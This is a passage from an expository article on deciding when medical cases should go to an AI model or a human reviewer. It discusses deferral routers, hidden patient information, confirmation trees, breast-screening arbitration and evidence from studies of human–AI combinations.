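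Fitting the router to past outcomes matters because a high score could mean that the model is using a shortcut, that it is using a real sign that people miss, or that the person's cues were estimated wrongly. If the score was unrelated to who was right in past cases, the fitted router will give it no weight and rely on confidence.

### The closest tests so far

*MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) comes closest to a divergence score. The router sends photographs of the retina to one of several experts to check for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Glaucoma enlarges the cup, a hollow in the disc where the nerve leaves the eye, so doctors commonly compare the size of the cup with that of the disc. The router calculates one risk from the AI model's analysis of the whole image and another from the cup and disc measurements alone. The gap between the two risks is one of its inputs, along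 with the model's uncertainty, the image quality and how unusual the image is.

On 899 test images, the AI alone was right 75.5% of the time and the full system 96.0%, with 43.7% of cases going to experts. Five other routing methods reached between 92.5% and 94.9%, but the comparison did not include a plain confidence threshold. The main experiments also did not test the router without the gap as an input, so they can't show whether the gap helped. The AI raised false alarms on more than a quarter of healthy eyes, and a stricter threshold for raising an alarm might have corrected many of those without human review. In the tests that varied the training method, the full system averaged 94.7% over ten runs, below the 96.0% in the main result.

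Even a perfect test of this input would not show which cues an ophthalmologist uses. The second risk estimate comes from a formula, and an ophthalmologist looking at the same photograph may rely on other cues.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) compares routers with different inputs, using 324 chest X-rays that real radiologists had read both with and without AI predictions. Routing between the AI and an unaided radiologist gave an accuracy of 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. The researchers then gave the router a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The table shows the accuracy of three kinds of router with that option.

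| What the router knows | Random forest | Boosted trees | Simple neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's output | 95.5% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Which condition is in question | 97.4% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Both | 96.2% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Both, plus features of the image | 96.8% | 97.0% | 93.1% |

The first row is close to a confidence baseline. Giving the router the condition in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, raised accuracy by 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points. This gain is the best available evidence that something beyond confidence can improve the choice of cases, and it came from a label that requires no extra work to obtain. Image features, where a difference in visual cues would have to show up, brought no consistent benefit. A divergence score would have to improve on a router that already uses both confidence and the condition label.

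The size of the overall gain needs confirmation. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were only 0.4 points more accurate than those who didn't, so it is surprising that adding the AI-assisted radiologists as an option raised the system's accuracy by 5.5 points. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, because no single radiologist had read enough of the images.

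Other systems look for differences after a person has read the case. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes RADAR, which checks chest X-rays for findings that a radiologist has overlooked. A detection model draws boxes around everything that looks abnormal. RADAR then discards every box that overlaps one of the radiologist's marks and returns the rest for a second look.

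RADAR found 204 of 263 missed findings, but only 44% of its suggestions were correct, so a radiologist would also have had to dismiss about 260 false ones. Vutukuri and colleagues simulated these misses by deleting one marked abnormality at random from about 30% of the abnormal X-rays. Radiologists had seen all of these abnormalities, and the ones they really overlook are probably fainter and harder for a model to detect too. Screening out X-rays that a second model classified as normal raised the share of correct suggestions to 48% but cut the share of misses found from 78% to 69%. The study did not compare RADAR with sending back the cases where the detector was most confident, or test RADAR with radiologists.

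RADAR compares conclusions, since a mark records what the radiologist decided was abnormal. An earlier system, CoRaX, described in *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (2024), adds eye movements, which could help distinguish regions the radiologist never looked at from those they examined and dismissed. Its developers also tested it on errors they had introduced themselves. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) used people's response times and the model's confidence to decide how to combine their labels for everyday photographs. Eye movements and response times can guide a second review, but they can't be used to decide whether a person should see the case at all, because they are only available after someone has seen it.

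### Why the cause of the difference matters

Suppose a router flags 200 cases with a high divergence score. The model is right on 160 of them and people are right on 140. If the router sends all 200 cases to people because of their high scores, the result is 20 fewer right answers than the model alone would give.

The hospital separates the same 200 cases by the cause of the divergence. In 100 of them, the patient's history contains useful information that the model never receives. In the other 100, the model relies on fine detail in the image that people don't use.

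| Cause of the divergence | Cases | People right | Model right | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful patient history | 100 | 90 | 75 | +15 |
| Fine image detail | 100 | 50 | 85 | −35 |
| All high-divergence cases | 200 | 140 | 160 | −20 |

Reviewing only the first group gains 15 right answers and brings the total to 175. A single number for the amount of divergence can't separate the two groups, because it is high in both. The router needs a separate input for each kind of divergence, and enough past cases of each kind to learn whether it favors review. If the errors within the first group are independent, 100 past cases would put the gain between about 5 and 25, just enough to show that review helps.

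Whether the 15 answers are an improvement over routing by confidence depends on how confident the model was. If it reported about 80% confidence on all 200 cases, a router that compared this with people's average accuracy of 70% would send none of them to people. Knowing the cause would then gain 15 answers that routing by confidence would miss.

But suppose the model had low confidence in 40 of the 100 history cases. It was right on 20 of those, and people were right on 36. On the other 60, the model was right on 55 and people on 54. A confidence router would send only the 40 to review and gain 16 correct answers, one more than the divergence router, with less than half the reviews. Using the divergence would not improve the choice of cases, even though the divergence was real and its cause was correctly identified.

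A limited review budget makes the comparison stricter. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, reviewing the 100 least confident ones gained 35 right answers. A hospital with time for only 100 reviews should not give up many of those reviews for a group of cases where review gains 15 right answers per 100.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Each case in the experiment needs a record of the model's answer and confidence, the answer of a person who had not seen the model's, and an outcome that depends on neither, such as a biopsy or later diagnosis. The person should have the information reviewers normally have, including the patient's history. Otherwise the study would remove one of the differences in evidence it is meant to test.

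The baseline router should be stronger than a threshold on the model's uncertainty. It should compare separate estimates of the model's and the person's accuracy, as one of the standard methods in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) does. It should also receive the type of case as an input, because that helped so much in the study by Sun and colleagues. The second router should be identical except that it also receives the divergence scores. A third could receive the same scores shuffled among cases with similar confidence. If it did as well as the second, the scores themselves would not explain any improvement.

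The researchers should train all three at one set of hospitals and test them, without further adjustment, at others with different scanners and reviewers. A score that only reflects the habits of one hospital's radiologists would probably fail at the new hospitals. The researchers should also choose how to measure cues before seeing the test results, because with 13 attribution methods available, one could easily look useful by chance.

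Each router must send the same share of cases to review, such as 10%, because a router that sends more can look better simply by using more of people's time. If measuring the cues also takes people's time, that time should come out of the same budget. The main result would be the number of remaining errors, weighted by how much harm they do.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose it includes 10,000 cases, and the baseline and divergence routers each send 1,000 to review, with 800 cases in common. Review adds 15 correct answers per 100 among the 200 cases that only the divergence router sends, and five per 100 among the 200 that only the baseline sends. The divergence router then gets 20 more cases right, an improvement of 0.2 percentage points. If exactly one of the person and the model is right on 30% of those 400 cases, the standard error of the difference is about 11 cases, so the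 result could be due to chance. The study would need about 24,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Radiologists could read far fewer cases. The difference between the routers depends only on cases that one sends to review and the other leaves to the model. Once the routers are trained, the researchers could run both on all 24,000 cases and ask radiologists to read only those cases, which would number fewer than 1,000.

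## Information the router cannot see

Hidden information is evidence that the reviewer has but neither the model nor the router can observe. For example, a reviewer may know that only one of two patients with identical chest X-rays has a cough. With enough data, a model could in principle match anyone who uses only the evidence it has, so hidden information is the most lasting reason to involve a person. But the router can't use this information to tell which cases need one. Nalisnick and colleagues proved how much a router must be able to distinguish, and what is lost when it can't.

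### How finely a router must tell cases apart

Their proof uses a broader idea of calibration than the match between confidence and accuracy. It starts from a grouping, which is any rule that assigns each case to a group, for example by the patient's age. A model is calibrated with respect to that grouping if, for every case,

*probability the model gives a diagnosis* = *share of cases in the same group that have the diagnosis*

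If 30% of X-rays from patients over 70 show pneumonia, a model calibrated by age group gives each of those patients a 30% chance of having it. A model with a single group for everyone gives every patient the same average risk. A model with a separate group for each case it can distinguish makes the best predictions possible from its inputs. All three models are calibrated, but they differ greatly in usefulness. In ordinary confidence calibration, the groups are the model's own confidence levels.

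A router's estimate of how likely the person is to be right is also a prediction, so it can be calibrated with respect to a grouping. Nalisnick and colleagues consider a router that follows the usual rule of deferring when this estimate exceeds the model's confidence. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the estimate is calibrated, that cases in the same group have the same model confidence, and that exact ties are negligible. Under these assumptions, the router makes as few errors as possible if and only if no group contains both cases that the person would judge better and cases that the model would judge better.

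The reason is that the router compares the same two numbers for every case in a group, so it must send all of them to the person or none. In a mixed group, some cases go to the wrong party. The cost of each is the difference between the two chances of being right:

*added error rate* = *share of cases misrouted* × *average* |*P*(*person right*) − *P*(*model right*)| *among them*

Coarse groups are therefore often good enough. If the model's confidence is 80%, the router can safely group cases where the person is right 85% of the time with cases where the person is right 95% of the time, because the person should get them all. The router needs finer groups where the person's accuracy crosses the model's. The accuracy of a radiologist who excels at a few rare fractures and is average at everything else may cross the model's many times.

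Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the router the model's output. Most deferral systems estimate the person's accuracy from the case alone, so they have to learn separately where the model's confidence changes. The theorem doesn't establish how many past cases a router would need to become calibrated, and the researchers supported their deferral results with mathematics rather than experiments on real reviewers.

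### A loss that more data cannot remove

A hospital can sometimes fix a router that uses coarse groups by collecting more past cases. Corollary 4.2 covers the situation where the person has information hidden from the router, so more cases don't help. The router can then use only the person's average accuracy over the cases it can't distinguish. It makes more errors than a router with the hidden information would, unless the person is better than the model on all of those cases or worse on all of them.

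For example, suppose the model is right 80% of the time on a large group of cases that look identical to the router. In half of them, the patient's notes contain a decisive fact, and the person is right 95% of the time. In the other half, the notes don't help, and the person is right only 55% of the time. The person averages 75%, so the router never defers, and accuracy stays at 80%. A router with access to the notes would send the person only the first half and reach 87.5%. Without the notes, the router loses 7.5 percentage points because it leaves the model to decide the half of cases on which the person is 15 points more accurate.

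The table varies how well the person does without the decisive fact.

| Person's accuracy with and without the fact | Average | What the router does | Resulting accuracy | Accuracy if the router had the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 55% | 75% | Never defers | 80% | 87.5% |
| 95% and 75% | 85% | Always defers | 85% | 87.5% |
| 95% and 85% | 90% | Always defers | 90% | 90% |

The hospital's records would not reveal the problem in the first row, because a person who is right on 75% of every kind of case would produce the same counts of right and wrong answers. The router's estimate of 75% is perfectly calibrated, and collecting more cases would only confirm it.

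The example assumes that the model is equally accurate in both halves. Nalisnick and colleagues make a similar simplification by using the model's confidence as its chance of being right. Confidence can't vary with a fact the model never receives, but accuracy can. If pneumonia is less likely without a cough, a model that diagnoses it in both patients will be wrong more often about the one without a cough. Suppose the model is right on 65% of the cases with a decisive fact and 95% of the others, which still averages 80%. A router with access to the notes would then reach 95%. If the two figures were reversed, it would gain nothing, because the model would be at least as good as the person in both halves. So hidden information helps a router most when it identifies the cases the model is more likely to get wrong.

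Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that fusion suits hidden information better than deferral does. One method they analyse multiplies the model's probability for each diagnosis by how often the person gives that answer when the diagnosis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This treats the person's answer as separate evidence from the model's. They tested the method on photographs of skin lesions with simulated people. When the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated image model also gave the best combined predictions. When the simulated person used the same image as the model, the best-calibrated model no longer gave the best combined predictions, because the method counted the shared evidence twice. The same problem occurred with real people's answers about photographs of everyday objects.

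Even fusion can fail if the person gives only a bare answer. In the example, suppose the model is 80% sure of pneumonia and the person says there is none. If the system has only the person's average accuracy of 75% to go on, the combined probability of pneumonia is still 57%. The system therefore always follows the model's answer, and accuracy stays at 80%. But if the person adds that the notes contained a decisive fact, the probability falls to 17% and the system follows the person's answer. Accuracy over all the cases then reaches 87.5%, the same as for a router that could read the notes.

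### Asking for the missing fact

*To Ask or Not to Ask* proposes a system that requests such information and gives it to a model. A standard model handles most cases alone. An enriched model receives the case together with something the person supplies, which could be a diagnosis, a test result or a statement of how sure the person is. A selector decides when to ask, using this rule:

ask if *expected loss of the standard model* − *expected loss of the enriched model* > *threshold*

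The loss measures error, and the threshold keeps the share of cases with a question within the review budget. For any two given models, this is the best possible rule based on the original inputs.

Like a router, the selector must decide before anyone has supplied the fact. But asking doesn't discard the model's answer, so a useless reply does little harm. In the example, deferring a random case lowers the chance of a right answer by five percentage points on average, while asking about it raises the chance by 7.5 points. With a review budget of 10%, a hospital that asked about randomly chosen cases would raise overall accuracy by 0.75 points, even though half of the questions would turn up nothing.

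The main test with medical data used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. The task was to decide whether each X-ray was healthy. The researchers simulated an expert by drawing each condition at random, with a probability equal to the share of physicians who had reported it. When the enriched model received only this expert's verdict on whether the X-ray was healthy, the system did no better than ordinary deferral and barely better than the expert alone. When the model instead received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, the system was up to about 5% more accurate than ordinary deferral.

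This agrees with the calculation that a bare answer adds little, but the experiment is weak evidence that asking would help in a clinic. The 5% gain came when the system asked in 90% of cases, and it outperformed both the expert and the model only when it asked in at least 95%, so it saved almost no expert time. The shares also pooled several physicians' opinions, whereas deferral used one simulated expert, so part of the gain may come from averaging out noise. The physicians judged the same X-rays that the model received, so the experiment tested the value of richer answers, not of facts that the model lacks. In a test with artificial data, the expert and the model did have different features, and asking was clearly better than deferral, especially when more than half of the cases went to the expert.

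A predictable mistake can also make a person's answer look less useful than it is. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts look too inaccurate to be worth buying, but subtracting the bias makes them useful. Their router learns a correction for each expert, human or machine, while it learns whom to consult. On four sequences of test data, it had a lower combined total of errors and fees than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. The method is for numerical estimates, such as a cardiologist's estimate of how much blood the heart pumps. The router still chooses before receiving the answer, so it can't identify in advance which patients the cardiologist knows something about.

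The person who supplies the fact need not be an expert. A hospital could have a receptionist ask every patient about a cough and enter the reply in a form that both the router and the model receive. But it is hard to know what to ask. No standard form would have included a question about whether the man in Meehl's example had just broken his leg. *To Ask or Not to Ask* uses the same kind of question for every case and leaves the choice of question to future work.

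### Reading first and acting on disagreement

A person who reads the case first can notice facts that nobody thought to ask about. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple rule that includes such a reader. One person and a model judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let *p* be the accuracy of each person and *m* that of the model, and assume that there are two possible answers and that all errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the model are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

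*accuracy* = *pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*mp*

With people right on 85% of cases and a model right on 90%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, this is 0.765 + 0.072 + 0.115, or 95.2%. The second person is needed only when the first person and the model disagree, so

*human readings per case* = 1 + *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*

which comes to 1.22. A majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree, would be right on 93.9% of cases and need about 2.26 readings.

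The tree always gives the same answer as a majority vote among the two people and the model. This limits its accuracy when the model is very good, because two people who are both wrong will outvote the model. If each person is right on 85% of cases, the tree is more accurate than the model alone only when the model is right on less than about 97% of cases.

Correlated errors lower that limit. Berger and colleagues represent correlation by letting the model and the second person each copy the first person's result on some fraction of cases. The table gives the results of their formula for the same accuracies, and κ again measures overlap in errors.

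| | Second person's errors independent of the first's | κ of 0.4 between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors independent of the first person's | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| κ of 0.4 between the model and the first person | 92.1% | 89.3% |

When both correlations are 0.4, the tree is less accurate than the model alone. Overlap between the two people lowers accuracy slightly more here than overlap between a person and the model, because the second person then tends to confirm the first one's mistakes.

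This effect can be large, as it was for 1,261 heart recordings on which three cardiologists mostly made the same errors. If two of them had been the first and second person, the tree would have been right on only about 87% of the recordings, averaged over every possible pair and order. That is slightly better than a majority vote of all three (86%) but far below the model's 93.7%.

Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the tree to existing answers from people and models in six datasets.

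| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a majority vote of three people, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other images | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Whether a defendant would be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| World events, forecasting competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

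The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human readings than the majority vote, and it outperformed even majority votes of 15 people. These results use the model threshold that worked best for the tree, but the gains held when the researchers chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others.

In all six datasets, however, the model alone was more accurate than the tree, even for predicting rearrest, where the model was only slightly better than the average person. The measured correlations had predicted this. The models are also dated (the one for ForecastBench was Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and a better model would probably widen the gap. For tasks like these, the reason to use the tree is therefore that at least one person approves every decision, which law or public trust may require. The tree may still be more accurate than the model where people have useful hidden information, but people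 had little opportunity to use any in most of the six tasks. The dermatologists, for instance, judged images instead of examining patients.

In the hidden-information example, the tree would recover part of the loss. If errors are independent within each half, it would be right on 97.9% of the cases with a decisive fact and 69.9% of the others, or 83.9% overall. That is about halfway between the blind router's 80% and the 87.5% of a router with access to the notes. The tree does worse than the model on cases without a decisive fact because people still have the deciding vote. It would also need 1.35 human readings per case, while the blind router needs none.

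### Who settles the disagreement

Breast screening programmes with two readers already use arbitration to settle disagreements, so an AI system can replace the second reader with few other changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a Google system and the records of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. In the simulation, ordinary readings fell by 46.4% and arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, but total reading time still fell by about a third. One reader with the AI found 231 cancers that two readers had missed, and missed 40 that two readers had found.

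Those gains depend on the people who settle the disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same system with real arbitration. Working in pairs, 22 readers decided the disputed cases among 45,602 women, following each screening centre's normal rules. The women's later records showed who had cancer, including cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next round three years later.

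| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Share of 723 cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of 723 cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, one reader and the AI together had flagged about 70 more cancers than two readers had. After arbitration, only about nine of those extra cancers were still flagged. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later. They also removed most of the false alarms, which is the purpose of arbitration. One reader with the AI was no worse than two readers by the study's margin of five percentage points, and using the AI cut reading time by an estimated 40%.

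The arbitrators often had good reason to reject the AI's findings. For 84 of the 93 women, the researchers knew where the cancer was. The AI marked the right place and nothing else in only 24 of these cases, and in 36 it did not locate the cancer correctly. An arbitrator who looks at the wrong place and finds nothing suspicious will reasonably clear the woman. Arbitrators can infer from a disagreement that one party is probably wrong, but they also need to know what evidence that party relied on.

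Some programmes use disagreement only to add reviews. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram as usual. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's marks visible. This design can catch cancers that people overlook, but it doesn't reduce the number of original readings.

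Whether a hospital has enough reviewers to check disagreements between a person and a model also depends on how often they occur. In the LungIMPACT trial, an AI system and the radiologists' reports differed on about 30% of chest X-rays, according to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The researchers capped reviews at 1,000 for each type of disagreement they considered less serious. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI and the reports disagreed about the presence, number, size or location of nodules in 546 of 650 scans. A chest radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two. The reviewer may have missed some of the same things as the other radiologists, but if a hospital reviewed every such disagreement, almost all of the reviews would confirm the original report.

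### Errors that nobody disputes

Any rule that acts on disagreement misses the cases in which the first person and the model make the same mistake. In the example of 1,000 cases, if their errors are independent, 15 of the 48 errors left after the tie-break are of this kind. With a κ of 0.4 between the person and the model, 59 of about 79 are. As overlap increases, the second person has fewer disagreements to settle, and a growing share of the remaining errors never reaches them. For example, if the first reader doesn't open the patient's notes, the reader and the model may both diagnose pneumonia in the patient without a cough, and the case won't go to a second reader.

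A hospital could check a random sample of the agreed cases. With a κ of 0.4, about seven in every 100 agreed cases would be wrong. But a checker who looked only at the same image would probably repeat many of those mistakes, so the check should include the notes and, where possible, what later happened to the patient. This check would also add to a workload that already includes at least one human reading for every case. A hospital with time to review only 10% of its cases can't use the confirmation tree, but it could still ask for a missing fact in that 10%.

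## What changes once routing is in use

Researchers measure error overlap by having people and a model answer the same cases separately. In daily use, the reviewer often sees the model's answer before giving their own, so the two answers are no longer separate. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, with two possible answers and independent errors, suppose the person sees the model's answer first and adopts it in 40% of the cases where the two would have disagreed.

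| | Person answers first | Person sees the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| Cases where only the person is right | 85 | 51 |
| Cases where both are wrong | 15 | 49 |
| κ | 0 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of a perfect router | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Errors removed by reviewing the 100 least confident cases | 35 | 21 |

The person becomes slightly more accurate, but review removes 40% fewer errors. A hospital that measured κ in separate readings would expect the results in the first column but get those in the second. The rate of adoption can also change over time. Radiologists using the tool for pulmonary embolism rejected its positive findings less than half as often by the second year, so an overlap measured in the first month could soon be out of date.

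### How radiologists used a model's predictions

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, first circulated in 2023 and revised several times since, shows how this happens. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw CheXpert's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The main analysis covered two kinds of finding, lung opacities and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, in patients drawn from 324 historical records.

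Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 different patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A third group read 50 patients without the predictions and then again with them. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when a prediction is added.

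Clinical history moved the radiologists' probability estimates 4% closer to the specialist panel's verdict. Predictions from the CheXpert model moved the estimates 18% closer to the model's own, but on average did not make them more accurate when measured against the panel's verdict.

That average combines gains and losses. The predictions improved radiologists' performance when CheXpert gave a finding a probability near zero, and worsened it when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

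To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

*log-odds after seeing the AI* = *b* × *evidence from the AI* + *d* × *log-odds before*

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Giving a machine's output too much weight, the opposite error, is called automation bias. The best-fitting version also assumed that the radiologists counted all of the AI's evidence, as if it came from a different image.

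Underweighting alone would do no harm, because a radiologist would still move in the right direction, only not far enough. Treating shared evidence as new can move the estimate the wrong way. Suppose 20% of patients have an opacity, and for one patient a radiologist's estimate is 30% and CheXpert's prediction is 40%. Because 40% is twice the usual rate, it looks like evidence of an opacity. But if the prediction reflects the same faint patch the radiologist has already considered, it adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 30% instead of rising to 38%, as it does with the fitted weights.

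In 22.5% of assessments, the prediction taken at face value pointed in the opposite direction from the information it added. Seeing the prediction made the radiologists' estimates worse in those cases, as the theory implies. They made the mistake of taking it at face value even though they had been told that CheXpert used only the X-ray and had studied 50 examples of its output.

The predictions did improve the average performance of 48% of the radiologists, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably indicates who will benefit, so a hospital could not easily identify those radiologists.

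The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given CheXpert's score, a price of $10 per reading and a range of costs for a missed finding. For lung opacities, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, they would instead see the prediction in most cases. The AI would still decide 21% of cases alone at a cost of $10,000 per miss, because radiologists would never overturn its prediction in those cases.

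The argument for letting either the person or the model make each decision alone depends on how people currently use predictions, and better training could weaken it. For now, when a hospital defers a case to a reviewer, it would probably do best to hide the model's answer, at least until the reviewer has recorded their own.

### When assistance helps

The order of reading also mattered in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), in which eight sleep medicine practitioners marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in brain-wave recordings. They worked either unaided, with a model's marks visible from the start, or with the marks shown after they finished scoring, as a check. The researchers had set the model to miss few arousals, so it made more false marks, which the scorers had to remove.

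The model alone and the assisted scorers both did significantly better than the unaided scorers. But performance was measured against the clinical standard the model had been trained on, so a scorer could improve just by adopting that standard's habits. Assistance also made the scorers more alike. This is useful if a diagnosis should not depend on who scores the night, but two scorers who agree because both followed the model are a poor check on it. When scorers used explained marks as a final check, their median performance on individual arousals was about 30% better than with unexplained marks. This also took more time, and most participants preferred having help from the start.

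The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

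| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 include AI alone |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If a hospital compared model-assisted doctors only with unaided doctors, it would usually find an improvement, but it could miss that the model alone would have done even better.

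In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with an AI that was right 73% of the time, people who were right on 81% of bird photographs reached 90% with its help. People who could spot only 55% of fake hotel reviews reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

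The later data give that idea less support. In 2026, combinations of people and AI clearly outperformed people alone only where the AI was stronger. Where people are stronger, a combination that outperforms people alone also outperforms the AI alone, so the earlier gain has not clearly recurred.

These losses mostly concern AI advice, since in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the 95% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. By 2026 there was more evidence that dividing the work is associated with better joint results, although Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. This evidence also supports routing only indirectly, because it concerns dividing a task into parts, while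 routing divides a set of cases.

Assistance seems to work better when people can tell which answers to trust. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants used AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC. With each 0.1 increase in AUC, the odds that a participant with AI would outperform both the participant alone and the AI alone rose by about half, and the margin over the better of the two grew by about two percentage points.

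Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with joint gains when participants learned whether they had been right, and with losses when they did not. This compares different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result. Radiologists often wait months to learn an outcome, if they ever do, so this kind of learning is slow.

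The MASAI trial is still the strongest example of assistance that helped in practice. Combining separate judgments from people and models can also work well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups outperformed both doctors and AI on more than 2,100 written patient cases, because doctors and AI made different errors.

The other risk is that people override correct answers, as they sometimes do with face matches and as arbitrators did in the British screening study. This risk grows as models improve. Suppose a face recognition system is right on 950 of 1,000 comparisons. A reviewer who catches half of its errors but also overturns 5% of its correct answers removes 25 errors and adds about 48. If the system were right on 990, the same reviewer would remove five errors and add about 50.

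### A different mix of cases

Routing also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. If six in 1,000 women have breast cancer and a router sends the 10% with the highest scores to a reviewer, that group might contain 90% of the cancers. About one woman in 19 in the reviewer's queue would then have cancer, compared with one in 167 in ordinary screening.

Reviewers should account for how routing changes the share of their cases that have disease. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment behaved as if a false alarm were about half as bad as a miss, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability of disease exceeds one third. Suppose an image shows something that multiplies the odds of disease by five. If 5% of patients have the disease, the probability rises to 21%, which is too low for follow-up. If routing has raised the share in the queue to 20%, the same finding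 raises the probability to 56%, and the patient needs follow-up. A reviewer who still assumes the old rate will clear patients who should return, while one who has heard only that the router sends "difficult" cases may overcorrect. Agarwal and colleagues warn that routing could change people's expectations in this way, but their calculation of the best assignment does not include this effect.

Hospitals could tell reviewers how common the disease is in the queue. They would also have to re-estimate the reviewers' accuracy from their answers on queued cases, because the router's original estimate came from people reading an ordinary mix of cases.

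Fatigue can also lower reviewers' accuracy. If accuracy on the 100 deferred cases in the example fell by 11 percentage points, as specificity did over the morning in the study of 197 radiologists, review would remove 24 errors instead of 35. Review would still be worthwhile, but a router that relied on the earlier accuracy figure would send reviewers some cases that it should have left to the model.

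Hard cases may also take longer. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, with a standard deviation almost as large. If the deferred 10% of cases take twice as long per case as the rest would, they use nearly a fifth of the time needed to read every case. It is therefore safer to set the review budget in minutes than in cases. Showing reviewers the AI's predictions would not offset the extra time, since it slowed the radiologists by about 4%.

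Changing the workload does not always do harm. In MASAI, specificity held up even though radiologists did far fewer readings. But they still read every examination at least once, so most of the cases they read were ordinary. A reviewer who saw only the cases a router selected would see a different mix.

### Missing answers and random audits

Before deployment, the hospital has a person's answer for every past case, but afterwards it gets one only for the cases that the router sends to a person. If the router leaves every case above a certain confidence to the model, the hospital gets no new human answers for those cases, and no statistical adjustment can supply them. The router could then go on leaving a group of cases to the model long after people had become better at them.

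The outcomes may be missing too. Doctors order biopsies and other tests mainly for patients who already seem ill, so a case the model wrongly clears may never get a correct label. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by having five specialists judge every patient. That works for an experiment with 324 patients but is expensive to do routinely.

Random audits can fill much of the gap. The hospital sends a small random share of the cases that the model would keep to a reviewer, who answers without seeing the model's output. Each answer then stands for several unread cases:

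*weight of a case* = 1 / *probability that the case goes to a reviewer*

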